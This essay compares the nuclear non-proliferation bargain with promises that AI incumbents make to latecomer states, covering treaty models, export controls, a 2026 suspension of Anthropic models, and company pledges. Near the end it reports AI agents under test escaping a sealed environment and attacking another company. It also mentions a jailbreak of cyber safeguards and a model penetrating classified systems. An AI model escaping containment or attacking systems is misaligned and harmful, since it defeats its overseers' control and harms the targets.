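In 2015 the political scientists Coe and Vaynman offered an explanation for why states might go without the bomb even if disarmament did not persuade them. It combines two familiar views of the treaty, as a grand bargain that states join because they gain from it and as a cartel through which the existing nuclear powers keep out competitors. They argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. Some states will always be tempted to build a bomb, and only joint pressure from the superpowers can stop them. But coercion takes so much effort that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly.

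On this theory, Washington and Moscow learned to work together because the spread of the bomb disrupted their alliances. Coe and Vaynman cite France's policies on NATO and the split between China and the Soviet Union. They tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They found support for it and concluded that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

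Historians have mostly welcomed the argument, with some reservations. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), Hal Brands makes a point that matters for Article VI, which is that states are willing to go without the bomb partly because they expect the great powers to stop their rivals from getting one. Leopoldo Nuti explains the superpowers' motives differently, putting more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the nuclear balance of the late 1960s, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe.

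If Brands is right, a non-nuclear state's main reward is that its neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons. It would get that reward whether or not the United States and Russia disarmed, which would help explain why so many states stayed in the treaty for decades while complaining about Article VI.

Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) worked out in more detail how the superpowers could have got others to join. He treats the treaty as a contract in which the nuclear powers use a mix of rewards and threats to get each state to promise not to build the bomb. Each state has a local rival. If both go without the bomb, each scores 0. A state that arms alone gains *z*, the intensity of the rivalry, but loses *c*, the cost of building the weapon, while its unarmed rival loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*.

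The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and impose a sanction *d* on states that stay out. A state will join if the reward at least matches what it would gain by arming, after subtracting the building cost and the sanction:

*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

Suppose the rivalry is worth 10, a bomb costs 3 and the sanction is 2. The state needs a reward of 5 to join the treaty. If the nuclear powers raise the sanction to 4, a reward of 3 is enough. Verdier adds a penalty for states that join and then cheat. This penalty has to rise with the sanction for staying out, because harsher sanctions push reluctant states into the treaty, and those states are the most tempted to cheat.

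Offering every state the same reward would be wasteful, because the nuclear powers would have to set it high enough for the most reluctant. Negotiating separately with every state would take too much time and effort. Verdier shows that the most efficient solution is to divide states according to how much they would lose by giving up the bomb.

| Cost of giving up the bomb | What the nuclear powers used | Verdier's examples |
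|---|---|---|
| Low | The treaty alone, with its access to civilian nuclear technology | Sweden, Mexico, Senegal, Morocco |
| Intermediate | The treaty plus a separate deal, such as a security guarantee, aid or a threat | NATO allies, South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine |
| High | Exclusion, sometimes with sanctions | India, Pakistan, Israel |

South Korea shows how a separate deal could work. When it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase.

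Verdier then examined when countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A formal guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent, except among members of the Rio Pact, the US-led alliance in Latin America, which were slower to join. Between 1977 and 1991 the ratification rate halved. He blames the drop on a split among the countries that sold nuclear technology. France, Germany and others were willing to build enrichment and plutonium plants for customers that the United States wanted to refuse, and the group meant to coordinate exports did not meet for thirteen years. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme in the early 1990s, the suppliers tightened their rules together, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others joined the treaty.

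Verdier says in a footnote that he leaves disarmament out of his model and that the two superpowers never kept their promise to negotiate it. The model still explains a good deal about which states joined the treaty and when, which suggests that Article VI was not a large part of what most states wanted in return for joining.

His dates could also support linkage, a possibility he does not discuss. Ratification slumped in years when the world's arsenals were mostly growing towards their 1986 peak, and it revived just as the United States and Russia began their deepest cuts. But changes in exports, inspections and disarmament roughly coincided with the end of the Cold War, so comparing periods cannot show which of these brought states into the treaty.

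### Why statistics cannot settle it

The same difficulty affects research on whether the treaty itself works. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thirteen statistical studies had looked for a relationship between the treaty and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

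One obstacle is that governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when a programme began and ended, and about whether some existed at all. Because so few states have built the bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

A more basic obstacle is that states choose whether to join. Some had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections then stood in their way. Later leaders of other states may have regretted joining but feared the attention that leaving would attract. The treaty constrained the last two groups but made no difference to the first. Researchers cannot tell these states apart, because any government that wants the bomb has good reason to pretend that it does not.

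Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in 2016 by matching members with non-members that looked equally likely to want nuclear weapons. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. They acknowledge that they could not measure everything that shapes whether a state wants nuclear weapons, but their checks indicate that the missing factors would have to be very influential to reverse the result.

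Even a perfect comparison of states inside the treaty with states outside it would not measure the harm done by the unmet promise in Article VI. That would require comparing states that saw the five nuclear powers disarm with states that did not, and every state saw all five keep their weapons. Statistics can help with narrower questions, such as whether governments that complain most about the lack of disarmament cooperate less. But a government might complain to justify a refusal it had already decided on.

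### What the public thinks in 24 countries

Opinion surveys give some idea of how far resentment about nuclear weapons might turn into demand for them. In June 2023, researchers asked 27,250 people in 24 countries the same questions online, using national samples matched to each population by age and gender. They asked about deterrence, including whether the respondent's country should build nuclear weapons, or more of them if it already had some. They also asked about disarmament, including whether respondents supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

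Large majorities in every country supported the ban. Support was almost the same in countries under American nuclear protection (about 75 per cent) as in other non-nuclear states (77 per cent). Yet in eight countries most people also wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or expand its arsenal. These included Egypt (85 per cent), Saudi Arabia (79), India (75) and South Korea (69), as well as Indonesia and Nigeria, which have ratified the ban. Across all 24 countries, 53 per cent approved of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on an ally.

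In every country most people held views from both sides. Someone who wants a world without nuclear weapons may still want their own country to have them as long as others do. Jaswant Singh made the same argument for India in 1998. If many people think this way, real disarmament might reduce the demand for new arsenals, but people who support disarmament would not necessarily refuse the bomb.

The survey cannot settle this. The researchers asked about preferences but did not test whether the five nuclear powers' record had changed anyone's mind. They questioned people at a single moment, during a war in which Russia was making nuclear threats, and say they cannot identify why respondents combine the two views. Governments also often ignore the public when they make nuclear decisions. Large majorities in NATO countries support the ban treaty, but no NATO government has joined it.

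### Resistance to stricter inspections

Indirect harm would most likely appear when the nuclear powers ask non-nuclear states for something the 1968 treaty did not require. They have made two major requests of this kind. One was to accept the Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection rules of the 1990s. The other, mainly from the United States, was to limit the spread of plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Such plants can make reactor fuel, which Article IV of the treaty arguably protects, but also material for a bomb.

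Knopf considers perceived unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and cooperation on non-proliferation. Non-nuclear states complain that they face new obligations while the nuclear powers have not met their old ones. He cites research showing that people often respond to unfair treatment with strong emotion, and reasons that some governments may refuse to cooperate even when refusing harms their own interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that for much of the developing world the regime's problems are "overwhelmingly" about fairness.

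Brazil's 2008 defence strategy states that the country will accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers have made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not signed the Additional Protocol. But it also enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it has other reasons to limit inspections.

The other members of the New Agenda Coalition share Brazil's view that the nuclear powers have broken their promise under Article VI. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have nevertheless accepted the Additional Protocol. Egypt has not, and it objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. Of the six governments, only Brazil and Egypt have refused the protocol, and both have a further reason to do so. The grievance alone does not seem to be enough to make a government reject the protocol's inspections, though it may well make a refusal easier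 to defend at home and abroad.

More widely, states have resisted limits on fuel production. Before the Obama administration took office, the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not produce material usable in weapons. Ford noted in 2010 that other countries were refusing to follow its example and that Saudi Arabia wanted the option to enrich uranium. He took this as evidence that talk of disarmament wins no concessions. A believer in linkage would reply that states are least likely to surrender a right they already hold under the treaty when the other side has not delivered what it promised for their last concession. Both interpretations fit the facts, and so does the simpler one that Saudi Arabia was reacting to Iran.

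Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol even though the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The holdouts matter disproportionately, because a state with no nuclear industry gives up little by accepting the protocol, while Brazil and Egypt, which have not accepted it, would give up more.

### Weaker cooperation and its other causes

Several explanations of non-proliferation's recent troubles leave out disarmament. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the troubles to a decline in the sources of American influence, and expect the United States to "pay more" for non-proliferation agreements in future. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* emphasizes competition among suppliers, because more countries can get what they need for a bomb when sellers stop coordinating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*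 warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime has depended on.

These explanations have better support than linkage for the biggest changes, such as the slump of 1977 to 1991. They also fit the history of which states got the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted the bargain. North Korea, the only state to join the treaty and then build a weapon, was small, isolated and in a long conflict with the United States. There is no clear case of a state building nuclear weapons because the five had neglected Article VI.

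The evidence for a loss of cooperation is weaker but fairly consistent. Governments have publicly tied their refusals to the unmet promise, which also took up much of the bargaining time at review conferences and helped produce the ban treaty. Some of those governments would have refused anyway. Knopf calls the effect "modest", which is a reasonable estimate, though it rests on his judgement of the arguments rather than on a measurement.

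Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the unmet promise could do more harm to non-proliferation in the future than it has so far. The superpowers were able to coerce the few states that resisted because most states complied willingly and because the superpowers acted together. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing stop acting together, the treaty will depend more on willing compliance. A government that has spent decades calling the bargain unfair would then have less to fear from leaving it.

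## The case that AI incumbents' promises would be no more credible

In June 2026 users around the world lost access overnight to two of the most capable American AI models, after the US government ordered the developer to shut out foreigners. Indian and Pakistani commentators compared the emerging AI order to the nuclear order, which both their countries had refused to join. Most objected that the stronger side can withdraw technology it supplies. That complaint is closest to Article IV of the NPT, on peaceful nuclear energy, and hardly any of them mention Article VI, on disarmament. Extending their argument to promises of later relaxation or restraint is an inference, though a short one, because an incumbent that can cut off what it already supplies can also fail to deliver what it has only promised.

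### Access as a lease

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, makes the comparison most fully. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered the world reactors, medical isotopes and training under Atoms for Peace, in return for American oversight. Ahmad thinks the United States leased its expertise rather than sharing it, "with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". He thinks American offers of AI to friendly countries work the same way, because Washington invites them to build "sovereign" AI with American chips, models and rules but can withdraw its permission when its calculations change.

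Ahmad's main evidence is Pakistan's experience of American sanctions, including the Pressler Amendment. This 1985 law allowed American aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so while Pakistan was helping the United States to arm the resistance to Soviet troops in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after those troops had left, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped. The timing suggests that American interests determined when the United States enforced the condition, although it broke no promise, since Pakistan knew about the condition. A latecomer might expect the same of an AI agreement under which the incumbent judges others' compliance.

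Atoms for Peace also has a reputation for favouring richer countries. Good Energy Collective's *State of Play* overstates this by claiming that the programme offered modern reactors to Europe but only research facilities to the global South. American companies built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, in the 1960s.

Indian writers drew similar conclusions after the June order. The Indian Express column *If India wants to play 'landlord' in AI ecosystem* predicts that governments will treat frontier AI "much like nuclear technology", with the countries that build the models able to turn access on or off. Another column in the paper, *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, calls access a privilege that Washington can "extend or revoke at will". Kapoor and Zutshi, writing for India's Institute for Competitiveness, warn that any country can lose access to frontier AI at any moment. A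 commentary from IMPRI, a research institute in New Delhi, likens the American position to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb.

C. Raja Mohan, a prominent Indian foreign policy analyst, draws a different lesson from the nuclear past. Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, a summary of one of his columns, reports that he thinks India hurt itself by claiming to be an exception and missing chances to cooperate with the United States. In a later column, *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, Raja Mohan (2026) urges India to build its own capability and deepen its American partnership. He also expects the contest between the United States and China to bring more export controls. He therefore disagrees with the sceptics mainly about what India should do, and he gives no reason to think that American promises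 are reliable.

### An illustrative model

None of these writers formally sets out when a latecomer should accept an incumbent's offer. The two-part model below does, but it is only an illustration with made-up numbers.

Suppose a latecomer is deciding whether to give up building frontier AI. *C* is what it loses by forgoing the technology, and *S* is what it gains at once because other states hold back too. The incumbent promises to relax the limits later. That relaxation would be worth *B* to the latecomer, which puts the chance that it comes at *p*. The latecomer joins if

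*S* + *pB* ≥ *C*

Let *C* be 10, *S* be 4 and *B* be 12. Others' restraint covers 4 of the 10, so the promise must be worth at least 6, which requires *p* to be at least 0.5. If the latecomer puts *p* at only 0.2, the promise is worth 2.4 and the whole offer 6.4. The incumbent would have to make up the missing 3.6 when the latecomer signs, with something the latecomer can use immediately.

| Situation | *S* | *p* | *S* + *pB* | Does the latecomer join? |
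|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doubts the promise | 4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | No, the offer is 3.6 short |
| It gives the promise even odds | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | Yes, just |
| It gains 10 from others' restraint | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes, without any promise |
| Others hold back whether or not it joins | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | No, the offer is 4 short |

Some advocates of strict limits think the third row describes AI. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing AI that could overpower every government. A state that agreed with him would accept limits without asking for anything later, but one that doubted the danger or thought it distant would put *S* much lower.

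The last row is a problem even for states that share Miotti's fears. India never joined the NPT, but *Memo from New York* (Alvira, 2026) argues that it benefits from the treaty, and much of that benefit comes from other states' restraint. A latecomer that expects the same from an AI agreement can stay out and still enjoy the safety that others provide, so their restraint gives it no reason to sign. With *B* at 12, *p* would then have to reach about 0.83.

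People also disagree about *C*. Business Standard's *Govt's AI strategy problem*, an Indian opinion column, claims that Indian companies lose little without frontier models. One of its writers is building a service to analyse millions of court orders and finds older and open-source models a better fit because they cost less. If that were generally true, latecomers would lose little by forgoing frontier AI and would not much care whether the incumbent kept its word. But the column is about what companies need today, and a state signing a long agreement would have to consider what its economy and armed forces might need in ten years.

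The second part of the model concerns the incumbent. When the time comes to relax the limits, *G* is what it gains by keeping its exclusive position. If others punish the breach it loses *L*, and *d* is the chance that they do. It keeps its word if

*dL* ≥ *G*

With *G* at 8 and *L* at 20, the incumbent needs to see at least a 0.4 chance of punishment to keep its promise. At *d* = 0.3, its expected loss from breaking the promise is 6, less than the gain of 8, so it breaks it. At *d* = 0.5, the expected loss is 10, so it keeps it. A latecomer can make the same calculation, and if it is confident that *d* will be 0.3, it should put *p* close to zero, however sincere the incumbent seems. Usually it will be unsure of *G*, *L* and *d*, and *p* is then its estimate of how likely it is that the incumbent's expected loss outweighs its gain.

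These numbers can change between the promise and the moment for keeping it. According to the "trickle-down" column in The Indian Express, AI systems help to build their successors, so the leader's advantage compounds and a follower's lag becomes permanent. Suppose the parties sign when *d* is 0.5, with *G* and *L* as before, and the incumbent intends to keep its promise. Ten years later its lead is worth more, so *G* has risen to 12. The latecomer, which has built nothing, matters less as a customer or rival, so *L* has fallen to 16. The incumbent is now in the same position as the baker after his neighbour has sold her oven. The expected penalty is 8, which is less than the gain of 12, so the incumbent breaks its promise.

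The incumbent also cannot easily make its offer more believable by promising more. If *B* doubles to 24, the latecomer needs to see only a 0.25 chance that relaxation will come. But if the latecomer's gain comes out of the incumbent's lead, the incumbent also gives up more by keeping the promise. If *G* doubles to 16, the incumbent keeps its word only when *d* is at least 0.8. This is a particular problem for promises to lift limits or slow down, since an incumbent that shares income instead gives up money but not necessarily its lead.

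The same terms fit the NPT, though this too is an inference. Many non-nuclear states had a low *C* and a high *S*, so they could join without believing the nuclear powers would disarm, and the nuclear powers faced a small *d*. Sceptics about an AI bargain expect incumbents to face an equally small *d* and latecomers a higher *C*, since far more people have a use for AI than for warheads.

### Offers of later benefits

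Dario Amodei of Anthropic made an early offer in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes the main passage. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy (the carrot). Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. Under this plan, even the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

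Anders Corr, who supports the plan, expects the democracies to turn their superiority into a permanent advantage. That would worry a state on the other side of the bargain, because it would then depend permanently on the coalition's goodwill. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, opposes the plan for another reason. It predicts that if the United States races China to build AI as capable as people, only the machines will win. Nobody would then have any benefits to share.

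Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, and he hopes the whole world eventually joins.

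Some of this is immediate, since members would get chips while they belonged. But Amodei gives the sceptics some of their best evidence about *G*. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. If a lead is worth that much, an incumbent would give it up only if it expected a severe penalty for keeping it. Amodei does not draw this conclusion, and his defenders can answer that the leader has no wish to use its advantage against its coalition partners. That answer is more reassuring to Japan or Germany than to a state that the coalition admits late and with reservations.

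Such a coalition could also grow without anyone trusting its promises. A state may join only because it expects to lose its supply of chips if it stays out, like the states that faced sanctions in Verdier's model of the NPT. Joining would then be poor evidence that the state believed it would receive the promised benefits.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) pays more attention to whether recipients would trust the offer. Under his proposal, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have a duty to share the benefits, especially with members in the global South. They could provide cash, training, computing capacity, subsidised access to models, or help adapting models to local needs. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the global South "understandably" feel that earlier programmes, such as the IAEA's, fell short of their aims. He therefore wants recipients to shape the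 commitments from the start, and suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members.

He also insists that benefits be "robust to their defection", meaning a recipient that leaves the agreement should not be able to keep its chips or its copies of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. This is sensible, because a state could otherwise sign, collect the weights and then build what the agreement forbids. But if a recipient cannot keep a benefit after leaving, the supplier can usually take it back. O'Keefe's agreement would expel states that broke its rules and cut them off from frontier AI hardware and software. He is fairly definite about how to handle a recipient that acts in bad faith, but has much less of an answer if the supplier does.

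### The tiered chip rule

The United States came close to making a conditional offer of this kind in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. The rest, including India, Israel and Poland, got quotas, which a government could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time.

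Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The withdrawal benefited middle-tier countries by ending their quotas, so it is weak evidence that Washington cheats latecomers. It is better evidence that American offers can be short-lived. A government that had begun negotiating to double its quota would have been bargaining over a rule that lasted four months, with no say in the rule or its repeal. According to the "trickle-down" column in The Indian Express, a looser, more discretionary system replaced the tiers, with Washington deciding country by country.

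American officials had reasons to hesitate. Carnegie Endowment (2024), writing before the rule came out, described the demand for American AI as a source of influence over "swing states". American companies also wanted foreign partners who could supply capital, land and energy for data centres. But there was also concern about powerful AI systems spreading, "even to ostensibly friendly nations". After the repeal, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets and might end the country's lead, while too little would let smugglers supply China and move a strategic technology to states, including those in the Gulf, that do not share American interests.

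Both sides of that argument are about American interests, and an election can shift the balance between them. A promise to relax AI limits in ten years would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

Policy towards China changed even faster. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision within months and took a share of the revenue. Ahmad concludes that such controls are "not rules at all" but leverage, and that a poorer country cannot plan a university or a health system around them. A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a regulation, but the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

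For now Washington is not offering a treaty. Ahmad reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, rejected multilateral governance of AI in favor of bilateral deals. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which shows latecomers that it values its exclusive position very highly.

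### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

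CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), from a digital policy project, explains that the government barred foreigners from using the models wherever they were, and that Anthropic's response shut out Americans too. Some later commentary wrongly describes the order as cutting off users abroad or shutting the models down. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures, lists Anthropic's statement as its only source. Much of what the public knows about the order's terms therefore comes from Anthropic, which had to obey the order and disagreed with it.

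Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It objected that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law, and the process used here did not meet that standard.

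Officials had grounds to fear the underlying capability, even if this jailbreak was trivial. In April, Anthropic itself had withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos got into almost all of their classified systems within hours. Any government that believed this would want to control who used the model.

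India lost access to Mythos when it had only just gained it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for the model, according to the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026). A month earlier, *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), a brief for a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, had warned that this kind of selective access was creating an asymmetry. Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in the major operating systems, and India still ran critical infrastructure on old software. India had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, in February (Hindustan Times, *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*), but its membership did not protect its access four months later.

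The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and access resumed from 1 July. This weakens the sceptics' case a little. Cutting everyone off was expensive for an American company with hundreds of millions of users, and it annoyed allies, so the quick reversal may mean that the penalty for such behaviour is already large. Or officials may simply have settled their security concern. The order also broke no known promise by the United States to a foreign government to keep the models available.

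The penalty could be smaller next time if companies can tell American customers from foreign ones. In June, both groups lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality. With such controls in place, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and fewer American voters and businesses would complain.

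The episode also affects what a company can credibly promise. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and said so, but had to stop within hours. Latecomers who accept limits in return for subsidised access from a company also depend on a government that has promised them nothing.

The complaint reached diplomats quickly. Before the G7 summit that month, a New Indian Express editorial, *As AI becomes new geopolitical tool, India must be a co-creator*, urged Prime Minister Narendra Modi to ask Trump for assurances that unilateral decisions could not disrupt technology partnerships overnight. The Indian Express reported that American officials told allies at the summit that they would reserve frontier models for "trusted partners". ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, a proposal for a negotiated India–US corridor, recalls that India won past export waivers for jet engines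 and drones only after sustained pressure from insiders and a push from the White House. A smaller country with fewer friends in Washington might not win such waivers.

### Company pledges

AI companies have also promised restraint, but mostly as statements of their own policy. Foreign states gave up nothing in return, so a company that changes its policy does not break a bargain with them. Sceptics can still cite such changes as evidence of how incumbents behave when restraint goes against their interests.

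The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly capable models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

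A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone while its rivals continue may lose its influence on the field without making anyone safer. Amodei gives another reason to keep voluntary policies flexible. He writes that when a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, some that matter little are likely to take up most of its compliance work, and the list may omit some of the biggest risks. He is discussing voluntary rules and legislation in general, not the pledge to pause.

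A sceptic would reply that the nuclear powers reason in much the same way. They say they will disarm when it is safe, and each judges when that is. In a close race few companies have a significant lead, so a promise to pause only with such a lead will seldom take effect. This comparison is an inference, and it omits an important difference. Anthropic announced its change openly and had never traded the pledge for anyone else's concession, whereas the nuclear powers still have to fulfil what they undertook in 1968.

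Amodei also asks for rules that his company could not rewrite. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models and government to have the legal power to stop a release. An incumbent that abandons a voluntary pledge because its rivals have made none might still keep a binding one that covered its rivals too.

An incumbent could keep a promise to restrain itself and still leave latecomers feeling cheated, because restraint can limit their access. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it gave up sales for safety, something sceptics say incumbents avoid. But the decision also left India without access to the model, which others could use to find flaws in their own systems.

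On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the commitments, which cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He has also said he will never "stifle" AI, which may explain why he chose a voluntary form.

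The accord is not a promise to latecomers and does not cover their access to AI, but it shows them what the United States and its leading companies were prepared to sign among themselves. Even the "imperfect obligation" that Castañeda proposed in 1967 was meant to be in the body of a treaty. The signatories of the accord accepted less than that, even though they all took part in negotiating it and shared a government. Latecomers would have much less influence over them. However, the accord was only days old when October began, and companies sometimes keep voluntary commitments because an auditor's report would embarrass them.

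### The Chinese alternative

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that latecomers can turn to other suppliers. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ahmad reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The "trickle-down" column in The Indian Express notes that these become more attractive to India when American models become harder to obtain. Each time Washington withdraws access, it risks losing customers and influence to Beijing.

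That pressure has limits. China has so far promised mostly training, which costs it little and does nothing to reduce its lead. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese authorities, too, have discussed restricting foreign access to some of their country's most advanced models, but had announced no decision by July. The same article cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else.

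Countries outside the two blocs have few alternatives. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, describes their narrowing choice between an American offer conditional on political alignment, a Chinese offer framed as inclusive, and a UN process meant to answer to all states. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) assesses the UN process and finds that it cannot bind the United States or China, though it can help other countries agree on common standards.

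An agreement that needed latecomers' consent might also end the competition between Washington and Beijing. Effective limits on frontier AI would require the United States and China to act together, much as Washington and Moscow did to stop the spread of the bomb in Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT. Once the two had agreed to withhold the most advanced chips and models, a latecomer that one of them let down could no longer turn to the other. The latecomer would have signed while both were competing for its support, but would still be waiting for its reward after that competition had ended.

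## The case that the nuclear record is a poor guide to AI

Sceptics expect AI incumbents to treat their promises as the nuclear powers have treated Article VI. Several specialists in nuclear policy and military technology would reject that comparison because they think AI and nuclear weapons have too little in common. Their objections are mostly about whether AI needs its own version of the NPT or the IAEA, so applying them to the incumbents' promises is an inference.

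### Differences that affect a promise

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear technology matters between states mainly because of the bomb. AI also becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, while a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. And AI has no ingredient as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest to such an ingredient, since a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers have taken Nvidia's best chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually.

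The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raised related objections in a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian. They observe that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI and move faster than states can regulate them. They add that nuclear material is much easier for inspectors to track than the components of AI. A summary by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, instead contrasts nuclear material with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt.

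A government that promises nuclear disarmament has to give up its own weapons, but one that promises restraint in AI mostly has to restrain private companies. It can do that by passing a law, which its courts can enforce, whereas no court has managed to enforce Article VI. Panda and LaRoche would probably welcome regulating companies by law, since they argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

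But the government has to want the restraint. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, reports that Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense when it held to its objections about the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a step the courts have since called unlawful. Gibbons also points out that the heads of AI companies answer to investors and have no democratic mandate. Even if a company sincerely promised restraint, its shareholders and its own government could therefore both press it to abandon that promise.

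A company might also break such a promise by accident. Gibbons contrasts the elaborate measures that keep nuclear weapons under their owners' control with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A nuclear power that has promised not to pass on its weapons can be fairly sure of keeping its word, but an AI developer has less control over what its systems do.

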